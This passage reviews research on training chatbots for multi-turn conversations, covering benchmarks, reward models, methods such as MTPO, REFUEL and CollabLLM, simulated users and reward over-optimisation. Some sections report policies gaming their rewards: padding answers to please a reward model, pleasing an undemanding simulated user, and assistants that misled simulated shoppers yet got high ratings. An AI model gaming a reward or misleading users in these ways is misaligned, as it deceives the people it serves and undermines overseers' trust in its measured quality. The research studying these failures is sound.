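| Model | Wins against its own single-prompt reply (%) | Wins against GPT-4, single prompt (%) | Wins against GPT-4, after a history (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5 | 69.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 |
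| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 | 88.5 | 83.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | 60.1 | 52.4 |

When GPT-4.1 replies with the conversation history, it clearly loses to its own single-prompt replies, but the history lowers its score against GPT-4 by less than a percentage point. Length is one possible reason for the difference, since AI judges tend to favour longer answers and only the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for this. A model may be behaving sensibly when it writes more briefly in the eighth exchange than in the first, and still lose the uncorrected comparison. For the Olmo models, the gap is large on both measures. Their published training data consist mostly of single exchanges.

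Graf and colleagues then tried to close the gap in a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model. They took single prompts from the model's training data and added earlier turns before each one, using paraphrases or related questions with replies from other language models. Because the original prompt stays at the end, a developer can reuse existing preferences between replies to it.

Training the model to imitate 10,000 such conversations raised its win rate against its own single-prompt replies from 30.1% to 42.9%. But its score fell from 81.3 to 76.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and from 66.7 to 61.4 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Adding 10,000 conversations to the preference data for DPO raised the win rate from 35.0% to 41.2%, while IFEval fell by only about one point and MMLU rose slightly. With 20,000 conversations, including some in which a language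 model played the user, the win rate reached 44.2% and the other scores hardly changed.

DPO is based on the Bradley-Terry formula, so here too a method that learns from comparisons got better at conversation when only the data changed. The added conversations helped even when they made up less than 5% of the preference data.

As a control, Graf and colleagues cut the added conversations down to one exchange each and trained on those instead. The win rate against the model's own replies was 40.2% for imitation, compared with 41.9% for the uncut version of the same mixture, and 38.9% for DPO, compared with 40.9%. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore came from having more chat data, regardless of conversation length.

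The comparison with GPT-4 gives a different result for DPO. The single-exchange data mainly improved replies to single prompts, raising their win rate from 42.8% to 50.1%, while the win rate after a history rose only from 37.4% to 38.6%. The gap between the two roughly doubled, from 5.4 to 11.5 points. With the uncut conversations, it stayed at about 6 points. With twice as many of them, replies after a history nearly caught up, and the gap fell to 1.3 points.

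### When a request arrives in pieces

The *TURNWISE* requests can be answered without the history. But people often leave things out of their first message, and the chatbot has to combine what they say over several exchanges. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this by splitting up ordinary benchmark questions.

In one of the questions, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then reveals at most one fact per message, and the melting may come last. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give 60 / 20 = 3 hours. After the user mentions it, the model should subtract the 8 snowballs that melt each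 hour and change its answer to 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours.

The team tested 15 models on 600 instructions for six tasks, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. They ran every conversation ten times, for a total of more than 200,000. Performance averaged 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces than when it came in one message. GPT-4.1's score, for instance, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic.

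When the researchers put all the pieces of the split instructions into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions didn't cause the problem. In multi-turn conversations, the models' best-case ability, measured as the 90th percentile of scores on repeated runs, fell by only 16%. But the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, so the same model might solve a problem in one conversation and fail it completely in the next.

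Laban and colleagues trace the failures mainly to early answers. Models fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a full solution, and then hold on to it when the user adds something that contradicts it. In a further test that supports this, the user repeated every piece of information in a single message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the repetition, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same information in one message with no earlier conversation. The main difference was that it no longer had its own earlier answers to mislead it.

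Zhang and colleagues expect a similar pattern when labellers see only the next message and prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question. But the experiment didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't confirm that cause. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost about as badly as the others. Developers train such models largely on problems with answers that a program can check, so human preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training that ends after one reply could produce the habit with either kind of reward, because neither would reflect how a hasty answer affects later turns.

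Newer models do only somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average accuracy loss in an early 2026 rerun was 33%, down from 39%. The gains were largest in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20%. Models have advanced a good deal since then, so these figures may already overstate the problem.

The simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could make the measured losses too small or too large. They never change their minds and always supply everything the model needs, so Laban and colleagues think real losses are larger. But few people hand out a request one fact at a time. When the researchers split instructions into fewer pieces, the two OpenAI models they tested still became much less reliable, even with only two pieces. That test used only 31 instructions, all complex enough to divide into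 eight pieces.

Tests with real follow-up questions also show a decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions that patients asked, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The test needs no simulated user, but it lacks Laban and colleagues' careful matching, so a patient's later questions may be harder than the first. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of support for people in crisis, reports a similar gap, with scores of 0.685 on conversations and 0.742 on single messages. The paper doesn't attribute the gap to a cause, because the conversations may be harder and the grading stricter.

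### What can people and AI judges agree on?

If the remedy is to compare whole conversations, someone has to be able to judge them. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 32,000 human preference annotations, covering both single exchanges and whole conversations. The conversations mix text and images, such as a user asking for a picture of a vase and then for changes to it. Annotators first rated each exchange on four qualities, including coherence with what came before. They then rated the whole conversation on five others, such as whether it left out a crucial step.

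Chen and colleagues trained some reward models on ratings of single exchanges and others on ratings of whole conversations, and found that those trained on single exchanges captured human preferences better. This counts against Shani and colleagues' view that raters should judge only complete conversations. One reason for the result may be the amount of data, since a conversation of five exchanges can supply five sets of ratings for single exchanges but only one for the whole conversation.

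Each kind of label also helped predict the other, though exchange ratings were easier to predict from conversation ratings than the reverse. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's overall preferences are more stable than their reactions to a particular reply. They also trained reward models on only the first few exchanges and tested them on later ones. Accuracy improved as the training conversations got longer, but the benefit faded for exchanges further ahead. A reward model can therefore learn something about long conversations from a dataset of short ones.

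Labels on single exchanges aren't always easier to get right. For *DistressBench*, clinicians labelled every reply in a set of conversations, and their agreement was about 0.03 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the final replies alone was 0.64. *DistressBench* withdrew its analysis of how quality changes from one exchange to the next because the labels couldn't support it. Crisis support is an unusual case, but the result suggests that labelling every reply in a long conversation may not fix the data.

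AI judges are cheaper than human ones, and both *MUSIC* and *TURNWISE* depend on them. In the *INTERMT* data, AI judges agreed with humans about 60% of the time on single exchanges and markedly less often on whole conversations. In a separate benchmark from the same paper, however, five models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, picked the option people preferred 50 to 54% of the time for exchanges and 51 to 55% for conversations. Guessing would give about 50%. The models did worse on conversations only when giving numerical scores, which correlated weakly with human scores for both exchanges and conversations.

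These figures show that AI judgements of conversations need checking against people's, which *MUSIC* leaves to future work. They don't show that Gemini 1.5 Pro picked its winners at random, because conversations with images are probably harder to judge than the text conversations in *MUSIC*. *RankJudge* (2026) offers a partial check. It generates conversations about a given document and inserts known types of error, so a developer can see whether a judge finds them without relying on a second judge. This works better for factual errors than for things like tact or timing.

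### Conversation or just length?

Language models have often handled long texts badly, and a long conversation is a long text. If that explains the losses, better long-context training may help more than conversational training data, and comparing whole conversations may help little if the reward model can't use them.

Length explains little of what Laban and colleagues found. Apart from the summarisation task, most of their conversations fit into 8,000 tokens, and the models did well when they got the same facts in one message. The *TURNWISE* conversations are shorter still, with a maximum of about 4,700 tokens. Lowering the randomness of the output didn't solve the problem in Laban and colleagues' tests. It shrank GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the information came in one message, but the gap stayed at around 30 when the information came in pieces.

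Length may matter more in other settings. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, including images, when the conversation is short, when it is long, and after compaction, which condenses the history to save space. GPT-5 grounded its answer in the right evidence at all three points in 76 of 100 cases. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B got much worse as the conversation grew, then recovered substantially after compaction, which is consistent with the amount of text being the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 continued to decline slightly after compaction, so shortening the history did not restore its performance.

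The evidence on reward models themselves comes from short conversations. *MUSIC* dropped any training conversation longer than 2,048 tokens and tested its reward models over three exchanges. Conversations this short leave little room for forgotten instructions or slowly accumulating errors, which are among the main reasons to judge whole conversations.

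## How can a model be trained on the outcome of a whole conversation?

A rating of a finished conversation doesn't show which replies led to it. If the baker gives a thumbs up after ten replies, the early question about the dough may be the reason, or a later reply may have made up for a bad start. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Methods for training on whole conversations differ mainly in how they solve it and how much simulated conversation they need.

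The crudest method gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. The policy holds several conversations from one opening message, and training makes every reply in the above-average conversations more likely and every reply in the others less likely. A helpful reply will turn up more often in good conversations, so this works in the long run, but it can be slow. Suppose ten replies each independently raise or lower the final score by a similar amount. When judging any one of them, nine-tenths of the variation in the score is noise from the other nine. Better methods estimate Q(x, y), the value of reply y after history x, and use it to assign credit.

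### Preferences between finished conversations

Shani and colleagues propose Multi-turn Preference Optimisation (MTPO), in which raters compare only finished conversations. A preference model takes two conversations with the same opening and outputs the probability that the first is better, without scoring either one separately.

One reason to avoid scores is that preferences can go in a circle. Suppose raters prefer conversations of style A to style B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No Bradley-Terry scores can fit this, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. No single style is best either. But a policy that uses each style a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any of them, so no opponent can beat it more often than it loses. In game theory, two players who both use this policy are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither can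 do better by switching. MTPO looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π's conversation beats π′'s conversation)

Both players also pay the usual KL penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the reference model π₀. The value of a reply is then

Q(x, y) = expected chance of beating the opponent after reply y − β × expected drift over the rest of the conversation

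The opponent starts from the opening message, not from the history x. If an early blunder in x has already spoiled the conversation, every reply to x can have a low value, because the opponent may have avoided the blunder.

During training, the opponent is the policy itself in its current version, πₜ. This is called self-play. The update is

πₜ₊₁(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x)^(ηβ) × πₜ(y | x)^(1 − ηβ) × exp(η Q(x, y))

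The new policy is a blend of the reference model and the current policy, with more weight on replies that lead to winning conversations, and η sets the step size. Suppose the policy still equals the reference model and asks about the dough half the time and guesses the other half. Conversations with the question win 60% of the time, and those with the guess win 40%. With η = 1, the policy will ask 55% of the time after one update. The next round needs new values because the opponent has improved too. At the equilibrium, each reply's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(Q(x, y) / β), the single-reply solution from earlier with Q in place of r.

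Shani and colleagues prove that after t rounds the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most a constant divided by t + 1. The proof assumes that the algorithm has the exact value of Q and can update every history separately, which is impossible with a language model. In practice, the policy holds two conversations from each opening, a frozen preference model compares them, and a second network learns to predict the outcome from any point. Each reply is credited with its estimated advantage, which is how much better the conversation went than the network predicted. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect sensible behaviour from chatbots but doesn't guarantee it. Even at an exact equilibrium, the policy would be unbeatable only by the preference model's judgment and only with the user it trained against.

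The same method also works with scores. In multi-turn RLHF, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the same comparisons and scores each finished conversation, and the policy is trained to maximise the expected score. The reward model applies a fixed standard, whereas MTPO judges each conversation against those produced by the latest version of the policy.

### A teacher, a student and a car dealer

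To test these methods, Shani and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue. A teacher model explains a topic, such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution, to a student model that may prefer discussions to lectures and act anxious or rude if it is lectured. The teacher isn't told the student's preference in advance. Google's Gemini wrote the original conversations, and the researchers trained small T5 language models on them to play the two roles. Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences for training and judged the final results.

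The single-turn baseline was stronger than ordinary reply-level training because its labels were already based on predicted consequences. Its judge saw the conversation so far and two possible replies by the teacher, and chose the one it expected to lead to a better interaction. Training on finished conversations still did better, especially with the larger model. In the table, "MTPO" is a variant whose opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

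| Gemini Ultra's preference | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTPO over single-turn training | 72% | 95% |
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn training | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO over multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

For a second baseline, the researchers continued the conversation to its end from each reply in a pair, then labelled the replies by which ending was better. Training on these labels worked no better than training on a judge's predictions of how the conversation would go. In comparisons judged by a smaller model, the policy trained on real endings won 48.5% of the time against the one trained on predictions, and multi-turn RLHF beat both about 60% of the time.

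Shani and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the endings came from an earlier policy, so the labels went out of date as training changed the policy. This is a general problem with value labels. The second is that comparing two replies to the same history doesn't show whether that history was worth reaching. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

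In a second environment, a car dealer tries to sell at the highest price, so the true reward is known. Standard reinforcement learning on the price reached an average of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 using only comparisons based on price, so training without the prices themselves lowered the result only slightly. When MTPO and multi-turn RLHF each had to learn a judge from recorded comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. MTPO's lead is a little surprising, since the comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry formula that RLHF assumes.

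The experiments used small, old models, with an AI student and an AI judge. They show that MTPO can produce conversations that Gemini rates highly, but they don't test whether a person would learn about photosynthesis from them. Shani and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept.

### Giving one conversation two endings

Methods built for single replies usually train only the last reply in a dataset conversation, so the policy is trained on histories it didn't generate. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that makes a small slip and confuses the student. The conversation no longer resembles the clean ones in the training data, and the tutor has never been trained to recover from its own mistakes.

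Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, have the policy write the whole history itself. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The policy talks to a simulated user for up to five exchanges.
2. The algorithm picks one of the policy's replies at random and returns to the history just before it.
3. The policy writes another reply there, and the conversation runs to its end again.
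4. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, R and R′.

Because both conversations share a history, R − R′ is an unbiased estimate of Q(x, y) − Q(x, y′). Any one pair may mislead, but the average is right. To use this estimate, Gao and colleagues start from the policy that best trades off value against drift from the previous version. It gives each reply a probability proportional to πₜ(y | x) × exp(η Q(x, y)). Taking logarithms and subtracting one reply's equation from the other's removes the unknown constant, much as in DPO, and leaves something a developer can fit by least squares:

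loss = [(1/η) × (log(π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x) / πₜ(y′ | x))) − (R − R′)]²

So the policy learns the difference in value directly, without a second network to predict outcomes. This saves a lot of memory when both networks would have billions of parameters.

The sourdough example shows why it matters that REFUEL uses the size of the difference. With the 95% policy, asking about the dough was worth 0.86 on average and guessing 0.68. But in 57% of individual pairs of conversations, both approaches lead to a right answer, and the guess is worth 0.1 more because it doesn't take up the user's time. In 38%, the question leads to a right answer and the guess to a wrong one, so the question is worth 0.7 more. In the remaining 5%, the question leads to a wrong answer and the guess is worth more.

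The average difference is 0.18 in favour of the question, and a least-squares fit will recover it. A rater who always picks the better conversation, however slight the difference, will prefer the guess in 62% of pairs. A model trained with MTPO on such choices would learn to guess, because MTPO maximises the chance of winning rather than the average quality. Real raters are less discerning, and if they followed the Bradley-Terry formula with these values, the question would win 54% of the time. Still, a policy that no other policy can beat isn't always the one that helps users most on average.

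Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared its conversations with those of the 8-billion model before this training. The comparison includes three other training methods with essentially the same loss, so we can separate the effect of the history from that of looking ahead. The figures are average win rates over five exchanges.

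| Replies that training covers | Histories from a dataset | The policy's own histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last reply only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Any reply, scored by how the conversation ends | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change adds two or three points, and the two together add about five. By the fifth exchange, the source of the history mattered more. Policies trained on their own histories won 57.8% and 58.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% and 54.6% for those trained on dataset histories. With 500 test conversations, each of these win rates has a standard error of about two points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single gap.

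The paper also reports that the small trained model beats the 70-billion-parameter model in long conversations. The small model had higher win rates in the fourth and fifth exchanges, at 57.2% and 58.6% against 53.0% and 55.4%. The large model did better in each of the first three and had a higher overall average, at 61.2%.

In a second test, the user's messages came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset, against 73.4% for last-reply training on the policy's own histories. Training on any reply in dataset histories won only 34.4%, which is worse than no training. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, all the methods were within about four points of each other. Fixed messages avoid the need for a simulated user, but a policy can't learn from them when to ask a question, since nobody will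 answer it.

REFUEL also depends on a reward model that can score a whole conversation. Gao and colleagues used existing reward models, but *MUSIC* pointed out that such models have usually learned from pairs of conversations that differ only in the last reply.

### Looking a few exchanges ahead

If a developer can simulate the user, the most direct way to value a reply is to try it several times and see what happens. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this with GPT-4o mini as the user. The simulated user has a hidden goal g, such as a particular article it wants to end up with. The reward for a reply is

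average over simulated continuations of R(whole conversation, given g)

where R adds up how well the conversation achieved the goal, a penalty for length, and an AI judge's rating of how engaging or interactive it was. To save computation, the simulation stops after a window of w exchanges. With w = 0, the reward covers only the reply itself.

One of their examples is a request for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes the code at once and wrongly assumes that the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. Another reply asks about these details first. An AI judge that rates immediate helpfulness scores the code higher. A reward based only on task success gives both replies zero, because neither contains correct code. The look-ahead reward is much higher for the question, because the simulated user answers it and the final code works.

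The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks: writing documents, coding and solving hard maths problems. In the document task, looking one to three exchanges ahead gave better results than rewarding only the immediate reply, even when both rewards had the same components. Looking two exchanges ahead seemed a good compromise between quality and computation. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the improvement comes from looking ahead, although the team used the same simulator for training and testing.

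Task performance improved modestly. Accuracy on the maths problems was 11.0% for the original model, 12.5% when it was prompted to ask questions, and 16.5% after the best training. The best version was trained online, on fresh simulations generated with the current policy. A version trained on simulations collected in advance reached 15.5%, and the online version also did better on the other two tasks. This is only weak evidence that value labels go out of date, because the online version also had more training.

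In part, the model simply learned to ask more often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%, and in 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

In a study with 201 people recruited online, participants wrote a document over at least eight exchanges with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted model or the trained one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people took 10.4% less time. People took longest with the prompted model, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions. So training taught the model something the prompt did not about when to ask questions. But the study included no model trained on immediate rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

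### Should every exchange get a reward?

Judging a conversation as a whole is most useful when the early replies affect what happens later, but often they don't. Someone might ask about bread, then about train times, then for help with an email, and a bad email is no evidence that the advice on bread was bad. For this reason, Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* for a preference at every exchange.

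Multi-step Preference Optimisation (MPO) treats training as a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with two players. Each player holds its own conversation from the same opening message. A judge compares the two conversations at every exchange, and each player tries to maximise the sum of its chances of winning. Like MTPO, MPO uses self-play and aims for a Nash equilibrium, but it gets feedback throughout the conversation. A second version, OMPO, adds a correction based on the previous round and in theory needs fewer updates.

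The most relevant test compares preferences over a finished conversation with preferences at each exchange, using the same algorithm for both. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of 13 conversational skills, and GPT-4o mini graded each exchange from 1 to 10. The untrained model averaged 6.22. One round of training raised the average to 6.46 with preferences over the finished conversation and to 6.63 with preferences at each exchange.

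The detailed results only partly fit the team's explanation. Feedback at the end did better in general reasoning (5.54 against 5.26) and in correcting earlier mistakes, where one exchange builds on another. But feedback at each exchange had its biggest advantages in applying instructions from the first message to later inputs (7.85 against 7.33), working out what a pronoun refers to (8.09 against 7.64), and telling apart similar-looking questions (8.95 against 8.52). These skills also depend on earlier messages. The two methods hardly differed on two sets of maths problems, where the steps of a solution build on each other.

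But this test can't settle whether judges should consider a reply's consequences. In the main conversation experiments, the algorithm estimated a reply's value by comparing it with other replies to the same history, ignoring everything that came after. So this was still reply-level training, though it covered every exchange and used the policy's own histories. The user's messages also came from the benchmark, so a good question from the model couldn't draw out a useful answer. Using the rest of the conversation to estimate value gave slightly better results for two rounds and about the same results after the third.

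Shani and colleagues found the opposite in Education Dialogue, where the student reacts to everything the teacher does and the judge evaluates the whole interaction. The two results are compatible because rewards at each exchange work well for a series of loosely related requests, while a final reward is worth using despite its noise when one reply affects the next.

The same choice arises in training agents that use tools or act in a simulated world, where rewards are often easier to check. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) varied how often an agent in a text adventure received a reward. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a starting success rate of 29%, trained with two common algorithms. PPO trains a network to predict outcomes, while RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others.

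| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The most frequent rewards worked well with both algorithms, but PPO gained nothing from the middle setting, so more frequent feedback isn't always better. Wang and Ammanabrolu also warn that badly designed intermediate rewards can mislead an agent.

They also trained an agent to fix software. Rewarding it only for passing every test barely improved on its starting success rate of 4%, because it almost never earned the reward. Rewarding it for the share of tests passed raised the rate to 22%. The second reward is more informative but not necessarily more frequent, which suggests that a developer can sometimes improve the final score instead of adding scores along the way. When AI models wrote the tests, the results were only 7% and 9%. The evaluation used just 25 tasks,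 so the exact figures don't mean much, but the lower results with AI-written tests are a bad sign for conversation, where real tests rarely exist and an AI judge is often the only option.

### What each method costs

| Method | Feedback it needs | Text it has to generate | Role of the simulated user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTPO | Choices between finished conversations | Two full conversations per opening | Answers every reply |
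| Multi-turn RLHF | The same choices, turned into scores | Full conversations | Answers every reply |
| REFUEL | A score for each finished conversation | One conversation and a second ending | Answers every reply, unless the messages are fixed |
| CollabLLM | A score for a conversation with a known goal | Several short continuations of each candidate reply | Determines the value of every candidate |
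| MPO with immediate comparisons | Choices between replies at every exchange | Several replies per exchange | None, if the messages are fixed |

CollabLLM can require a lot of simulation. With four candidate replies, three continuations of each and a window of two exchanges, the developer has to simulate 24 exchanges to train on a single history. REFUEL needs at most ten to compare one pair of replies in a five-exchange conversation, but it needs more pairs to average out chance variation because it bases its estimate on a single ending for each reply. MTPO trains a second network on every conversation, and that network can then judge replies without further simulation. However, the network takes up memory and makes errors on unfamiliar histories.

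Human feedback is also hard to collect. People could in principle compare MTPO's finished conversations, though reading two long ones takes time. They couldn't realistically read every branch that CollabLLM explores. In the experiments above, AI models supplied nearly all the judgements.

### The trouble with simulated users

A policy trained with a simulated user learns what works on the simulator. Wang, Yuan and colleagues put a bound on how badly this can go. Let δᵢ measure how far the simulator's next message differs from a real user's at exchange i, counting from 0, and let H be the number of exchanges. If no single reward is larger than Rmax, then for any policy

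|real performance − simulated performance| ≤ Rmax × the sum over i of (H − i) δᵢ

If the error δ is the same at every exchange, the bound is 15δ × Rmax for five exchanges and 210δ × Rmax for twenty. An early error counts for more because it affects every later exchange. The bound grows this fast only if there is a reward at each exchange. If only the final outcome is rewarded, the same reasoning gives 5δ and 20δ. Both are worst cases, and a simulator may differ from real users in ways that hardly matter.

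Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that language models asked to play a user tend to accept wrong answers and give away the solution too early. A policy trained with such a simulator can score well by pleasing an undemanding user. They therefore train the simulator on real people's messages first. They report that training in simulated conversations beat training on fixed histories, and that the better simulator improved results further.

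Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test so far in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained the same small assistant, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. AI judges, given the user's goal, scored each finished conversation.

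Then 283 people tried the assistants. The one trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so training had produced no measurable improvement, even though the assistant's reward had gone up. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57% with the role-play version.

Suh and colleagues tried to improve the role-playing simulator. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the basic version won 55% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 60%, and adding personalities, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator gave a win rate of 68%. Using a larger model raised the win rate only to 63% for the role-playing simulator, but to 75% for the fine-tuned one. The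 advantage was greatest in creative writing, role play and editing, and there was no clear difference in maths or coding, where the user's reactions matter less.

This makes the earlier results look less secure. CollabLLM and the main REFUEL experiment both used role-playing simulators, and the student in Education Dialogue learned from conversations that Gemini generated. Real people did like CollabLLM, so role-playing simulators can be useful. They may work better when the task is narrow and the simulator has a definite goal, such as a finished document. But a gain measured only with the simulator used in training is very weak evidence of a gain with real people. Suh and colleagues found that testing an assistant with an unfamiliar simulator exposed much of the problem, and developers could easily adopt this check.

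Other work from 2026 focuses on improving the simulator. *TRACER* (2026) trains it on real dialogues, then by reinforcement learning in conversation with a fixed assistant. It aligns each simulated conversation with a real one and uses the alignment both to reward the simulator for the whole session and to assign credit to its individual messages. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) trains a simulated shopper to sound like a real user and to give feedback that fits the item that user wanted.

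Real data is also limited because it records how people responded to older models. The WildChat messages that Suh and colleagues used for training come from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. If a newly trained assistant asks more questions than those models did, the simulator has to extrapolate how people would respond, and its predictions can't be checked without asking real users.

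## Why does a fixed reward model fail as online training continues?

A reward model goes out of date in much the same way as a simulated user. The reward model learns from replies that one version of the policy wrote, and then training changes the policy. The policy soon writes replies unlike any that the labellers compared, so the reward model's scores for them are less reliable. Some of those scores will be too high, and training steers the policy towards the overrated replies.

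Suppose labellers preferred lists of eight possible causes for the flat loaf to lists of three. The reward model may learn that more causes make a better answer, which fits every list in its training data. The policy then learns to list thirty causes, which raises its score even though the baker would prefer eight.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the true quality of a policy trained against a fixed reward model usually improves for a while and then often declines, while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and the main remedy is to keep updating the reward model with feedback on the policy's current outputs.

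### Measuring the decline

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many replies, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons from the gold model, then trained a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to track the true quality of the policy's replies.

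With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting policy, whose score is set to zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, for example, the gold score peaks at 0.74 when d is about 7.4 and falls back to zero when d reaches about 20, after which further training leaves the policy worse than when it started.

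Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to replies that fall outside the proxy's training data. The decline was smaller for proxies with more parameters or more data. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, helped no more than stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without it. They warn that the KL result may depend on their training settings.

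### Collecting feedback again

Instead of stopping for good at the peak, a developer can repeat a loop:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Check some of its replies against the real standard, and stop when true quality falls.
3. Collect fresh feedback on what the policy writes now.
4. Update the reward model with that feedback and resume training.

In the bread example, labellers would now compare lists of thirty causes with lists of eight, and the reward model would learn that thirty is too many. Fresh labels also help because the value of a reply changes as the policy gets better at continuing the conversation, which is a separate problem from over-optimisation.

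Gao, Schulman and Hilton extended their formula to k rounds of this loop. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up:

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the values above, a single round loses all its gains by d = 20. Four rounds that each cover a quarter of that distance would reach a gold score of about 2.8. The extra term depends only on β, so more rounds don't remove the part of the shortfall that α captures, such as noise in the proxy's scores.

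*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the loop for four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million. In the first round, the gold score eventually dropped below zero, but by the fourth it stayed positive even when the policy had moved far from its starting point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

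They also found that training each new reward model on every comparison collected so far worked better than using only the newest data or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from the original model each round gave the most reliable results. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model, so a developer has to notice the decline early or be willing to discard a trained policy. Restarting also means that the experiment isn't a direct test of the formula, in which each round builds on the last.

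Neither study can show what happens when the raters are wrong, because the gold model is right by definition. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers gave high ratings to assistants that had misled them, and fresh ratings from the same shoppers would only have reinforced the problem.

### Why conversation makes this harder

When a policy answers single requests, training changes the replies the reward model has to judge, but not the requests. In a conversation, training also changes the history, because the policy writes part of it. If the policy learns to ask more questions, the reward model may have to judge a fifth question in a row, when the conversations in its own training data had one or two in total.

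Wang and colleagues prove that, at any exchange, this mismatch between the old histories and the new ones is at most the sum of the changes in the policy's behaviour at all earlier exchanges. If an update changes one reply in twenty, up to 9 × 5% = 45% of the histories could be different by the time the policy writes its tenth reply. If the changes are independent, the figure is about 37%. A good reward model may still judge many of these unfamiliar histories correctly.

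A fixed reward model still becomes outdated when the policy trains on its own histories. In REFUEL, for instance, Gao and colleagues used an existing reward model, and the conversations it scored became less and less like its training data as the policy changed.

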